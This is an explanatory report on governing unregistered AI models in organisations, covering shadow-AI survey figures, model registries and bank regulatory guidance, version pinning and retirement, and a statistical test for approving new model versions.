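# Human approval before acting on outputs of unregistered AI models

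## What counts as an unregistered model, and how common its use is

An AI model is a trained computer program that takes an input, such as a question, a photograph or a loan application, and returns an output, such as a paragraph, a label, a score or code. Many organisations keep a model registry (bank guidance calls it a model inventory), which lists the models they have reviewed and allowed. Each entry records the model and its version, owner, permitted uses and approval status. A model is unregistered if it has no valid entry for the version and use in question. Staff and software use unregistered models anyway, and somebody then has to decide whether the organisation may act on their outputs.

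A version is one fixed state of a model. Providers can retrain or adjust a model and keep selling it under the same name, so a clerk who sends the same question in March and in June may get answers from two different versions without noticing. A model also differs from the tool people use to reach it. ChatGPT, for example, is a tool that can run several models, and dozens of other tools can share a single model. Registries list models, but staff surveys cover tools because those are what staff see.

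Acting on an output means letting it change something beyond the screen it appeared on. For example, a housing officer sends a letter that a model drafted, a programmer merges its code into a product, or a lender refuses a loan because of its score. TechTarget's *4 strategic approaches to effective shadow AI governance* lists typical tasks that staff give to unapproved tools, including answering customers' inquiries, screening applicants' CVs and drafting contracts. It also counts as acting when no person takes the step and one program passes the output to another, which issues a refund or deletes a file. Deciding a case based on a summary counts even if the reader copies none of it, but reading the summary without using it does not.

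### Approving a model and approving an output

Model approval is permission to use a model for a stated purpose. An organisation gives it once and reviews it later. Output approval is permission to act on one output. A named person, the approver, gives it and is responsible for that decision.

Approving a model and approving its individual outputs can't fully replace each other. Suppose a model that drafts benefit letters gets the amount wrong in 2 letters out of 100. An approver who checks one letter has a 98% chance of seeing a correct one and learns almost nothing about the error rate, which only a test on many letters can reveal. But nobody can tell from the error rate which letters are wrong, so an organisation that relied on model approval alone and sent 10,000 letters a year would send about 200 with the wrong amount. Some faults also can't be seen in any single output. If a CV-screening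 model ranks women slightly lower than equally qualified men, each rejection can look reasonable by itself.

An unregistered model lacks the first permission, so the approver's check of a single output has to make up for tests that nobody ran. That check is sometimes enough. For example, a programmer can read and test a short function no matter which model wrote it. But an underwriter who sees only a credit score can't tell whether it is right.

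Butler (2026), in *Shadow AI in government*, recommends that public agencies' policies separately specify which tools are approved and who is accountable for reviewing AI-assisted output before anyone uses it. The recommendation comes from Thomson Reuters' research institute and has no legal force. In Thomson Reuters' *Future of Professionals Report 2026* (2026), 47% of respondents put final responsibility for an error in AI-assisted work on the individual professional. On that view, the person who uses an output is its approver, whether or not a policy names one.

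### Six ways to lack a valid entry

A registry entry ties a decision to a particular model, version and use. Considering each part in turn gives six ways a model in use can be unregistered. The list follows from the definition above, not from a published standard.

| Why there is no valid entry | Example | What the organisation knows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody submitted the model for review | An analyst summarises complaints with a free chatbot | Nothing, until someone asks |
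| The model is hidden inside a vendor's product | After an update, a payroll package starts drafting replies to staff | The product, but not the model inside it |
| The entry covers another use | A model approved for meeting notes ranks job applicants | How well it writes meeting notes |
| The model has changed since approval | The provider puts a new version behind the old name | How the old version behaved |
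| Nobody has verified the model's identity | A reseller advertises a well-known model and may be running a cheaper one | What the seller claims |
| Reviewers refused the model | A team keeps using a transcription tool that the legal department turned down | The reason for the refusal |

No single rule suits all six. A rule strict enough for the last row, where reviewers looked at the model and said no, would also halt work every time a provider silently updated a model that passed its tests last month. Requiring only one manager's signature may be reasonable after a small update, but it would also let a manager overturn a refusal without learning the reason for it.

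The remedy also differs. After a version change, the organisation can rerun its old tests and compare the results. With a hidden model, it has to ask the vendor, and staff who use the product may not know that it contains AI. Butler, citing the software company Zylo, notes that unapproved AI use often happens inside approved platforms, where it is hard to detect with ordinary network monitoring. If it is unclear which model produced an output, someone has to identify the model first, because test results for a named model are worthless if a different one wrote the output.

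Several rows can apply at once, and it isn't always clear whether a use is approved. In a survey for the security company BlackFog (2026), 34% of respondents said they used free versions of tools that their company had approved. An employee could honestly answer that such a tool is approved because its name matches the registry, even though the version and the provider's terms for handling data may not.

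An unregistered model may be better than anything in the registry. The web page *49% of Employees Use AI Tools Their Employer Has Not Sanctioned* contrasts a marketer who runs an unapproved transcription tool over a public webinar with an engineer who pastes production data into a consumer chatbot. Both would count as users of unsanctioned AI, though the engineer could do far more harm. According to the same page, the count also rises when an organisation has not yet classified a tool already in use.

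### How many people use unapproved AI

Butler defines shadow AI as employees' use of AI tools without the knowledge or approval of the IT department. Published figures for the share of staff who do this range from about a quarter to just over half. The figures are based on different questions, so their average would mean very little.

BlackFog reported one of the highest figures. Sapio Research surveyed 2,000 employees for it in November 2025, half in the UK and half in the US, all at companies with more than 500 staff. According to BlackFog's release, 49% "reported using AI tools not sanctioned by their employer at work". The release does not include the survey question. BlackFog sells software that stops data from leaving a company, so a high number helps its business.

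Lenovo's *70% of Enterprise AI is Uncontrolled* reports that 70% of employees use AI every week, but this includes approved use, so it does not support the headline. The figure for unapproved use is "up to one third operating beyond IT oversight", from a survey of 6,000 full-time employees at organisations with at least 1,000 staff, in twelve countries, in December 2025 and January 2026. Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* gives the finding as a range, between one-fifth and one-third of workers. HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* reports two other results from the same survey: 22% of AI users said their employer provides no AI tools, and 31% said it provides no training. The range may have come from these two figures, which are close to its ends, but Lenovo does not say so. If it did, the range measures missing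 tools and training, and is at best indirect evidence of unapproved use. The release also advertises Lenovo's managed device and security service.

Thomson Reuters surveyed 1,816 professionals in law, tax, audit, accounting, compliance, risk and global trade across 62 countries in March and April 2026. It found that 34% use AI tools "their organization hasn't sanctioned, in ways it can't see", which is also the wording of the finding, not of the survey question. Butler's article gives a figure of about 27% for government professionals but doesn't say how many responded. With 100 of them in a random sample, sampling error alone would be about nine percentage points either way, more than the seven-point gap between 27% and 34%. Thomson Reuters sells CoCounsel, an AI product for these same professions, and its report argues that general-purpose tools are not good enough for their work.

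The gap between BlackFog's 49% and Thomson Reuters' 34% may come from differences in who was surveyed and how the questions were worded. The lawyers and auditors in Thomson Reuters' survey have professional duties of confidentiality that many office staff do not, so they may be more careful, or more reluctant to admit unsanctioned use. A tool that a manager knows about and tolerates could also count as unsanctioned for BlackFog but not fit Thomson Reuters' description of use that the organisation cannot see. Sampling error explains little of the gap, since it comes to only two or three points in random samples of this size. Growth over time cannot explain it, because the later survey has the lower number.

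Respondents' ignorance of what their employer has approved probably matters at least as much, because employees can only report unapproved use if they know what is approved. LexisNexis (2026) found that 53% of the professionals it surveyed use generative AI without formal approval. In the same survey, 28% said their organisation has no policy on generative AI, and 42% were not sure whether one exists. Where there is no policy, everyone who uses AI does so "without formal approval", so the 53% figure does not separate staff who broke a rule from those who had none to follow.

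The sponsors all have a commercial interest in high numbers, so the figures are best treated as rough, though not necessarily false. Together they are decent evidence that unapproved use is common in large organisations, but poor evidence of its rate in any particular one.

### Verizon's 45% is a different measure

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), an annual study of security incidents, covers roughly November 2024 to October 2025. Its executive summary reports that 45% of employees regularly use AI "(authorized or not)" on their corporate devices. This report is the source of the often repeated claim that shadow AI tripled in a year, from 15% to 45% of employees, but the 45% includes employees who use only approved AI.

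Verizon itself seems to have started the confusion. The summary of its press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), reports that use of unapproved "shadow AI" tripled to 45%, but the body describes the same rise as "frequent usage of AI tools". Verdict repeated the summary's version. The baseline confirms the description in the body. Verizon now gives that baseline as 15%, and DomainTools, writing about the previous year's edition, reported that 14% of employees routinely accessed generative AI systems on corporate devices. The page *49% of Employees Use AI Tools Their Employer Has Not Sanctioned* also carried the Verizon claim until it was withdrawn and replaced with BlackFog's figure.

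Verizon's data allow a crude estimate of something closer to unapproved use. In the 2026 edition, 67% of users reached AI services from their company devices through non-corporate accounts. If that share applies to the 45% of employees who regularly use AI at work, then about 30% of all employees do so through accounts their employer does not control. The same calculation with the previous year's figures (72% of 14%) gives about 10%, so this kind of use probably tripled. Personal accounts are only a proxy for unapproved tools, since staff can open them with approved products, and monitoring company devices misses what staff do on their own phones.

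### What the surveys cannot count

Employees can report the tools they chose themselves, but they usually cannot report a model inside a vendor's product, a version that changed without notice, or a service that runs a different model from the one it advertises. Every survey above therefore misses nearly all use in these three of the table's six rows, and the true share of staff who work with some unregistered model could be well above 49%.

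The surveys also focus mainly on the data employees put into AI tools, whereas an approver is concerned with the outputs. BlackFog reports that 33% of employees have shared research or data sets with unsanctioned tools and that 23% have shared financial statements or sales data. Verizon finds that staff submit source code to outside AI models more often than any other material. Neither reports how often employees acted on the outputs, such as by sending a letter or merging code that a model wrote. Sharing data and acting on an output can happen separately, since an employee can leak a payroll file to a chatbot and ignore the answer, or send a customer a wrong answer without leaking anything.

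In BlackFog's survey, 51% of employees also said they had connected AI tools to other work systems without the IT department's approval. This is the closest the survey comes to a measure of how often people act on AI outputs. Some of those connections may only let the tool read a calendar, but others could let an output trigger the next step before anyone has looked at it. If the 51% and the 49% who used unsanctioned tools are shares of the same 2,000 people, at least some employees connected employer-approved tools to systems those tools weren't approved for.

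## What registration records and who approves it

Each step of registration settles a question that stays open for an unregistered model. The eight steps below combine elements described by bank regulators and by law firms advising banks, but they are not a published standard. In the example, a bank's complaints team wants a language model to summarise complaints about card payments and propose refunds.

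| Step | What the entry might contain | What nobody knows without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request | Complaints team, 2 February 2026, about 10,000 complaints a year | That the model is in use, where, and how often |
| Named owner | Head of complaints | Who can explain the model, receive reports of errors and switch it off |
| Stated use | Summarise written complaints about card payments and propose a refund | Whether the model was meant to produce this output at all |
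| Evidence | Provider, exact version, the provider's test reports, its terms for handling data | Where the model came from, and which faults its maker already knows about |
| Validation | Results on 500 closed complaints, with every error listed | How often the model is wrong, and on which cases |
| Decision | Approved by the head of operational risk on 20 March 2026, with reasons | Whether anyone with authority accepted the remaining errors |
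| Conditions | Refunds up to £100; a clerk reads the complaint as well as the summary | Which safeguards the tests assumed |
| Expiry | 20 March 2027, or earlier if the version or the use changes | Whether the evidence still describes the model |

For an unregistered model, the output approver has to find out what is in the right-hand column or accept not knowing it.

Much of the detail behind these steps comes from two US documents. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, is joint guidance from three bank regulators on the statistical models banks use, for example to predict which borrowers will default. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, introduces a framework for its examiners in *Super Intelligence* (2026). That framework mainly concerns generative AI, which writes text or code, and AI agents,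 which take actions such as sending a payment.

A stated use helps only if someone can check outputs against it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026), advises banks to document purpose and boundaries "in testable terms", including what the system may do, what needs approval and when it must pass a case to a person. For example, "Proposes refunds up to £100 and never closes a complaint" is testable, whereas "Helps with complaints" is not, because almost any output fits it. Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) adds that banks may need both the purpose statement and the system's activity records to judge whether an agent stayed within its authority.

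Validation estimates how often a model is wrong, which is what a person approving single outputs most needs and lacks. The Federal Reserve and its partner agencies divide it into a check of the model's design, a comparison of its outputs with real outcomes, and monitoring while it is in use. For the complaints model, the comparison could use 500 closed complaints for which the bank already knows the right refund. If the model gets all 500 right, and they are a random sample of the complaints to come, the bank can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.6%. A model that failed more often would get through 500 cases without a mistake less than one time in twenty (0.994^500 ≈ 0.05). An error rate of 0.6% would still mean 60 wrong refunds in 10,000 complaints. And if only 20 of the 500 involved payments in a foreign currency, the model could get all 20 right and still have an error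 rate of nearly 14% on such cases. The bank might then leave foreign payments out of the permitted use until it has tested more of them.

Somebody still has to decide whether 0.6% is good enough. The Federal Reserve guidance recommends that banks set out who is responsible for development, validation and monitoring, but leaves them to choose who approves a model. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), lists "approval authority at meaningful lifecycle gates" among the supports for good governance, which means that someone can reject a model at set points, such as before launch or after a major change. The approver shouldn't be the model's owner, who asked for it and presumably wants to use it. If the approver rejects the model, the registry should also record the refusal and the reason, or another team may start using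 the model without knowing it was rejected.

The test results depend on the conditions, because a language model's answers vary with the instructions the bank sends with each complaint, the documents the model can look up and the tools it can call. A clerk who pastes a complaint into the same version of the model through a public website leaves all of these out, and so uses a setup that nobody tested.

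SR 26-2 sets no fixed interval between validations, so each organisation picks its own expiry date. A date alone is not enough for generative AI. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that testing at one point in time may be insufficient when model updates, new prompts or a vendor's modifications can change a system's behaviour. The example entry therefore also expires when the version or use changes.

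### Why an entry must join a version to a use

An entry that reads "Model A: approved" covers every version of Model A and every use of it. If the model has two versions and two uses, such as summarising complaints and ranking job applicants, there are four combinations, and testing one leaves the other three untested.

*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) cites a well-known example of a change between versions. On one benchmark, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months, and its users had no older version to return to. A bank that had approved "GPT-4" would have had the same entry before and after the change. The entry also has to state the use, because the bank can infer very little from a fall in accuracy on prime numbers about how the model performs on complaints.

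According to the Federal Reserve guidance, even a sound model with accurate outputs can carry high risk if someone misapplies it. Under the guidance, a bank should consider further analysis and review its existing controls before extending a model to a new use.

The organisation needn't fill in the whole form for every team. If twelve teams use the same model version, it can keep the provider's documents in one shared record and link twelve use records to it, each with its own owner, tests, decision and conditions. An output approver then checks for the link between the version and the use.

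### The engineers' registry is a different record

Software engineers also use the term "model registry" for a tool that stores and labels model files. A common example is MLflow, an open-source program for managing machine-learning work. When an engineer saves a trained model under a name, MLflow gives it a version number and can link it to the training run that produced it. Other programs can then load that version directly from the registry.

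That identifies the file very well, but it doesn't show that anyone approved the file for screening applicants. The registry may also contain dozens of experimental versions that engineers never meant to use. The risk department's inventory may show an approval for "complaints model, spring version" without identifying the file. A model that the bank reaches over the internet may not be in MLflow, since the provider keeps the file.

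The two records work best when the inventory entry identifies the exact file. Engineers can do this with a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if the file changes. A matching hash is good evidence that the file in use is the one the bank tested, but not that the model works well. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that a trained model's behaviour can't be inferred by inspecting its file, and that a hash can't confirm the model came from the training procedure its documents describe, because training can't be repeated bit for bit.

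A model's presence in a public collection proves even less about its safety. Cesarano and Monperrus note that in February 2024 researchers disclosed that about one hundred models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, could run malicious code on the computer of anyone who loaded them.

### What US bank regulators expect

SR 26-2 took effect as guidance on 17 April 2026, replacing SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on which US banks had based their procedures for testing and documenting models. The OCC issued the same text as Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026), and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) also joined in the guidance.

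In the guidance, the agencies call it "common industry practice" to keep comprehensive information on models in use or under development. They describe an effective inventory as one with enough information for the bank to understand the risks of each model and of all its models together. They don't require an inventory or prescribe its fields. The guidance as a whole is unenforceable: "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Regulators can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or to unsafe banking practices.

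The guidance is also narrow in scope. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates, which leaves out simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that only follows fixed rules. In a footnote, they also exclude generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", but add that a bank's own risk management should guide its controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover. The law firm Orrick suggests in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) that banks reassess their inventories, since the new definition may exclude tools that the old one covered.

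A bank could follow SR 26-2 closely and have no language model in its inventory. An output approver who finds no entry for a chatbot therefore can't tell whether nobody reviewed it or another department did and kept the record elsewhere. A single registry for language models and the models SR 26-2 covers would solve this, and so would cross-references between two separate lists.

In April the OCC said that the agencies planned to publish a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". Such a request asks for comments and imposes no rules. It was still planned on 12 June, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, and on 9 July, according to the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). The request doesn't appear to have come out by late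 November. The FDIC's request for comments on its IT examinations, covered in FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, is a separate document.

The OCC's framework of 4 November 2026 partly fills the gap. Following an executive order, the OCC (2026) uses "super intelligence" for what the law previously called artificial intelligence, so the title doesn't limit the framework to extremely capable systems. In Morrison Foerster's summary, a bank may document what a system is and isn't designed to do, who or what may call on it, which data it can reach and when a person must review its work. The bank's inventory may link these limits to the system's owner, origin, autonomy and monitoring. This is close to the entry in the table above, but it is optional. Steptoe notes that the framework creates no new expectations and that the OCC doesn't expect banks to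 assess themselves against it.

Examiners nevertheless ask questions that are hard to answer without an inventory. According to CNA's unnamed sources, examiners have begun asking banks to map their use of AI in areas such as lending and sanctions screening. In October, Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reported that US regulators were also asking whether banks use Chinese-developed AI and whether they can track and audit the decisions of AI agents. A bank that records only the name of a software product may not be able to answer either question.

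### Other inventory rules, and the EU's public database

CRA describes international approaches to model and AI risk as increasingly divergent. Their approaches to inventories differ mostly in how much they specify and whether they list models or whole systems.

In supervisory statement SS1/23, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority asks banks that calculate capital with their own models to keep a comprehensive model inventory. It suggests comparing each model's intended use with its actual use, which would catch the meeting-notes model that someone has started using to rank applicants. Guideline E-23, from Canada's financial regulator, OSFI, is more detailed. It covers AI, takes effect in May 2027, and includes the model's version, owner and approved uses among the inventory fields, which brings it closest to the joined entry described above. The AI risk guidelines that the Monetary Authority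 of Singapore (MAS) proposed in November 2025 would have financial institutions keep an inventory of their AI, which can cover uses and systems as well as models.

Two broader texts apply outside finance. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, is voluntary and recommends that organisations have a way to inventory their AI systems, with effort in proportion to risk. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI, and organisations can be certified against it. Its controls cover documentation, suppliers and keeping each system to its intended use. An organisation would struggle to apply these controls without a list of its systems, although none of them is called an inventory.

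These five texts set out what an organisation should record before it acts on a model's outputs, but none sets a rule for acting on a single output from a model missing from the inventory.

The EU's AI Act provides for a similar-sounding database with a different purpose. Providers of many high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, will have to enter them before putting them on the market, and public authorities will have to register their use of such systems. Much of the database will be open to the public. Citizens and regulators can use an entry to confirm that a system exists and see what its provider intends it for, but the entry doesn't mean that the company buying the system has approved it. A private employer's CV-screening product could be in the EU database while its model is still unregistered in this report's terms, because the employer hasn't assigned it an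 owner, tested it on its own applicants or decided to use it.

### Models the buyer cannot inspect

Most organisations buy their AI, and the seller usually doesn't share the code or training data. The Federal Reserve guidance applies the same principles to vendor models as to models built in-house, even though a bank may receive less information about them. Under the guidance, the bank should try to understand the vendor model's design, development data and performance, and then monitor its results.

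The bank can run its 500 closed complaints through a vendor's product as easily as through its own, because comparing outputs with outcomes doesn't require access to the code. But the results won't show whether the product will behave the same way on unfamiliar cases, or whether its training data included similar complaints, which would make the test too easy. For that, the bank depends on the vendor's documents. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers* recommend obtaining the provider's audit report or certification and checking it for gaps relevant to the customer's own use. For example, an excellent audit of how a vendor protects data may not cover wrong refunds.

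In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company recommends that institutions consider using an outside assessor when the assessor could obtain evidence they can't. The argument is reasonable for a vendor that will open its files to an auditor but not to every customer, though the company has a commercial interest in such assessments.

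A model hidden inside a vendor's product is harder to check because the vendor often gets it from another company. Greenberg Traurig warns that the bank may have no contract with that company, yet remains accountable if the product harms customers. The bank's contract with the vendor may also predate the product's AI functions, so National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* suggests an addendum that covers downstream AI providers, material changes, incident reports and audit rights.

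If a vendor won't disclose the model's version, the buyer can't complete a valid entry as defined here. The buyer could refuse the product, or it could record the product's release number, mark the model's version as unknown, and make the entry expire sooner. The entry should mark this second option as an exception, because otherwise an output approver will read the release number as proof that someone knew which model was running.

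### The paperwork objection

Registration can become an exercise in filling in forms. US regulators saw a similar problem in their own 2023 guidance on vendors and other third parties, which they proposed replacing in September 2026. According to Mondaq's *US Federal Banking Agencies Propose Revised Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), the agencies found that the guidance's detailed examples had become "de facto checklists" and that banks followed the process instead of judging the risk. The 2023 guidance remains in place for now. On 13 November, the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) announced more time for comments.

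The agencies' complaint deserves some weight because they see many banks' files. But The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* (2026) reports that the complaint rests on supervisory experience and stakeholder feedback. It also reports that the agencies expect the proposal to count as deregulation, which gives them a reason to stress the burden. The article does not address whether banks with fuller records make fewer mistakes.

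A complete entry could still prove little, because someone can type "validated" without testing anything or attach a provider's brochure as evidence. The best defence is to ask for entries that another person can check. An entry that reads "Wrong refund in 3 of 500 closed complaints, test file attached" lets an auditor run the file again on the same version and see whether the count comes out near 3, which "Validated: yes" does not. The Federal Reserve guidance gives internal audit a similar role, judging whether the bank's practices are rigorous and effective without duplicating the validators' work. An auditor can also look for models missing from the registry, for example by comparing it with the invoices from AI providers.

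Shorter forms for low-risk uses make registration less work and may keep staff from bypassing a slow process, but they also make entries less informative. Under SR 26-2, oversight of models that a bank considers immaterial may consist of identifying them and monitoring their performance and conditions of use. An output approver who finds an entry for such a model knows the bank is aware of it, but still has to ask whether anyone tested it.

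## When a new version needs a new approval

A registry entry can stop matching the model in use without anyone in the organisation deciding to change anything. The main safeguard is version pinning, which means calling one fixed version of a model instead of a name that the provider can redirect to a newer version. Pinning prevents only some of the changes in the table below. In the table, weights are the numbers a model learns in training, a system prompt is the set of standing instructions sent with every request, and tools are programs the model can call.

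| What changes | Example | Does pinning prevent it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The provider redirects a name | A name that always means "the latest model" | Yes, if the provider also offers a fixed version |
| The provider retires the version | The approved version shuts down before its approval expires | No, requests start to fail |
| Software falls back to another model | A program calls a second model when the first is overloaded | No, the second model needs its own entry |
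| Someone compresses the weights | Engineers shrink a model to run it on cheaper computers | Only if the pin identifies the exact file |
| Someone trains the model further | A vendor retrains on last year's complaints | Only if the retrained model gets a new identifier |
| Someone edits the system prompt or adds tools | The complaints model gets access to the payment system | No |
| The provider changes the software around the model | A fix to the way the model receives images | No |

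### Redirected names

According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company released `chat-latest`, a name for the model ChatGPT currently uses, on 5 May 2026. It then assigned the name to new versions on 28 May, 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November, about every six weeks. If a bank had tested `chat-latest` on 5 May, its results would have been out of date after 23 days. OpenAI recommends other models for production use.

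Pinning works well when the provider keeps the old version available. On 13 January 2026, OpenAI redirected the names of several audio and video models to newer versions and listed the dated names of the old ones. Software that called `gpt-realtime-mini` got a new model that day, but could have kept the old one by calling `gpt-realtime-mini-2025-10-06`. Providers don't always offer a fixed version. In *Feature Request*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user wrote that `gpt-5-chat-latest` worked best for their task but they had no way to pin it.

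A model name without a date may refer to one fixed version or move to newer ones. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, undated names such as `claude-sonnet-4-6` have each referred to a single fixed version since the Claude 4.6 generation. The older `claude-sonnet-4-5` pointed to the most recent dated version. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, the short name `opus` still moves to newer models over time. The person who fills in the registry therefore has to look up each provider's naming rules. Anthropic's *Get a Model* describes a request that returns the full identifier behind a short name. A program could send this request every night and compare the result with the registry.

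Even a pinned model can behave differently from one week to the next. Anthropic promises not to change the weights or configuration behind an identifier, but says that updates to its request router, safety classifiers and sampling software occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. OpenAI made a larger change on 25 September 2026, when it fixed a bug that had degraded how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna understood images. It kept the same model names but advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. In March, after a smaller fix of the same kind to GPT-5.4, it had told customers they didn't need to do anything.

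### Retirement and fallbacks

Pinning can't keep a model available forever. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three months for specialised variants, but sometimes only two weeks for previews. It may give less notice for safety or compliance reasons. When it retires a model, it also retires any versions that customers have trained further. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives a minimum of 60 days' notice for publicly released models. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they host, so a version can still be available from one supplier after another has retired it.

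The bank in the earlier example approved its complaints model until 20 March 2027. If it had pinned `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, it would lose access on 11 December 2026, when OpenAI shuts that version down, more than three months before the approval expires. The recommended replacement is GPT-6.1 Sol, but the bank's 500 test results are from the older model. The entry should include the retirement date, and someone should start testing a replacement when the retirement notice arrives.

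Some conditions in the old entry may also be impossible to carry over. Many organisations set a model's "temperature", which controls how much its answers vary, to zero. Anthropic removed that setting from the version of its programming interface dated 21 October 2026, and GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept custom values either. An organisation can also lose access to its tests. OpenAI scheduled its platform for storing and running evaluations to shut down on 30 November 2026, so a bank that kept its 500 complaints only there would have to move them before it could run a comparison.

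A retired model usually fails visibly. Anthropic says that requests to a retired Claude model return an error and do not go to a newer model. But the model can change without warning if a programmer has set the customer's own software to try another model after an error. The software may also switch when the first model is overloaded. In that case, only outputs from the busiest hours come from the second model, and a spot check on a quiet morning would miss them.

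In *Phorecaster 365*, Kazemzadeh and Naderi (2026) propose a stricter arrangement for pharmaceutical sales forecasts. When a forecast fails, their system holds it, quarantines it or issues an approved fallback. They have not shown that the design works in a real company, but the rule is easy to copy. A fallback model needs its own entry for the same use, and without one the software should stop and alert someone.

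### Changes the organisation makes itself

If the complaints team adds "be generous to long-standing customers" to the system prompt, the model may propose different refunds even though its version still matches the registry. OpenAI gives some combinations of model and software their own names. Its healthcare configurations, released in November 2026, pair existing models with software for clinical questions and a dedicated index of medical sources, and have names such as `gpt-6.2-astra-healthcare`. An organisation can identify its own combinations by numbering its prompts and tool lists and recording the numbers beside the model's version.

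Compression is harder to judge because it sounds harmless. Engineers often store each weight with fewer bits, which makes a model smaller and cheaper to run. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) measured what this and nine other kinds of update did to small classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. Storing the weights in eight or four bits changed almost no answers, and the median loss of accuracy was zero. Halving the rank of the weight matrices also shrinks a model, so an engineer might describe either change as "a smaller build of the same model". But halving the rank changed about 15% of answers and lowered accuracy by a median of 14 percentage points.

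The same experiments included language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, trained to classify text, whose old and new versions classified up to 31% of cases differently. Some retrained versions were measurably worse even though only the random starting point or the data sample had changed. Those models are tiny by current standards, and Balachandran tested no hosted commercial models, so his figures can't be used to predict how often a hosted model's answers will change. They show that the type of update is a poor guide to its effect. The drop in GPT-4's accuracy on prime numbers mentioned earlier occurred in a commercial model, but Chen, Zaharia and Zou reported it in 2023, so it is weak evidence about today's versions.

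### Equal accuracy with 60 new errors

Suppose a benefits office tests two versions of a model on 1,000 closed claims, each of which should be either granted or refused. Each version makes 100 errors, but 60 of the new version's errors are on claims that the old one got right.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old version right | 840 | 60 |
| Old version wrong | 60 | 40 |

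Both versions are 90% accurate, so a report that gives only the accuracy would show no change. But the new version would give a wrong decision to 60 claimants who would have received the right one from the old version.

The 60 corrected claims may not make up for the 60 new errors. The office's staff have probably learned where the old version fails. If most of its errors were on claims from self-employed people, and a clerk already checks all of those claims, the clerk would have caught many of the errors that the new version avoids. The new errors may be on claims that nobody checks, in which case more wrong decisions would reach claimants even though the model's accuracy had stayed the same.

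It is more reasonable to have someone read the 60 cases and check whether the new errors have something in common and whether they do more harm than the errors they replace than to reject every update with a new error, because an office that did that would never update. This check requires the old version's answer to each case as well as its overall score. An office that saved those answers can make the comparison even after the provider has withdrawn the old version.

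### A test that needs labels only where versions disagree

The benefits office already knew the right answer to every claim, but on new cases somebody has to work out the right answer, or label, which can take an expert an hour. Balachandran's test, DISCERN, reduces this work. It needs both versions of the model, a supply of real cases and people who can label some of them. The organisation also chooses in advance the largest rise in the error rate it will tolerate (ε, say 1 percentage point) and the chance of a false verdict it will accept (δ, say 5%).

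1. Both versions answer every case, and a program records how often they differ. Call this rate ρ.
2. If the versions give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so the case adds nothing to the difference between their error rates. That difference, Δ, is the new version's error rate minus the old one's, and it can't be larger than ρ. Once the program is confident that ρ is below ε, the new version passes without a single label.
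3. If the versions disagree too often for that, people label a random sample of the disagreements. A case counts as +1 if only the new version is wrong, −1 if only the old one is wrong, and 0 if both are. The program divides each count by the probability of choosing that case, so if people label half of the disagreements, each one counts double.
4. The program keeps a running confidence interval for Δ. The new version passes when the whole interval is below ε. It fails when the whole interval is above zero, and otherwise the test continues.

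With probability at least 1 − δ, the test never gives a false verdict, no matter how often staff check the results or when they stop. An ordinary test with a fixed sample size loses its guarantee if people keep checking and stop when they like the result. Staff may use another AI model to pick the disagreements that look most suspicious, as long as every disagreement keeps some minimum chance of selection. If that model picks badly, staff waste labels, but the result is still valid. Staff must not pick a case because a customer complained about it, since that choice would depend on whether the answer was wrong.

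Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of labels needed grows as ρ²/ε², compared with ρ/ε² for a method that can't identify where the versions disagree. Balachandran also proves that no method can improve on either rate. At a disagreement rate of 12%, as in the benefits example, this in theory reduces the number of labels by a factor of about eight.

In his main experiments, the confidence interval did not contain the true difference in only 1 of 4,290 runs. The test caught 651 of 660 deliberate regressions of at least two percentage points and raised no false alarms in 2,406 opportunities. At a tolerance of one percentage point, 56% of the runs with acceptable updates needed no labels. Acceptable updates with more disagreement needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when people labelled every case. The results are strong, but they come from one independent researcher who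 replayed stored data, and he plans to release the code only when the paper is published.

#### Limits of the test

The new version in the benefits example would normally pass because its 60 new errors and 60 corrections cancel out, making Δ zero. Only passing at step 2 limits new errors, because every new error is a disagreement between the two versions. An organisation that cares about new errors has to count them separately during step 3. It can also run the test separately for groups it names in advance, such as self-employed claimants.

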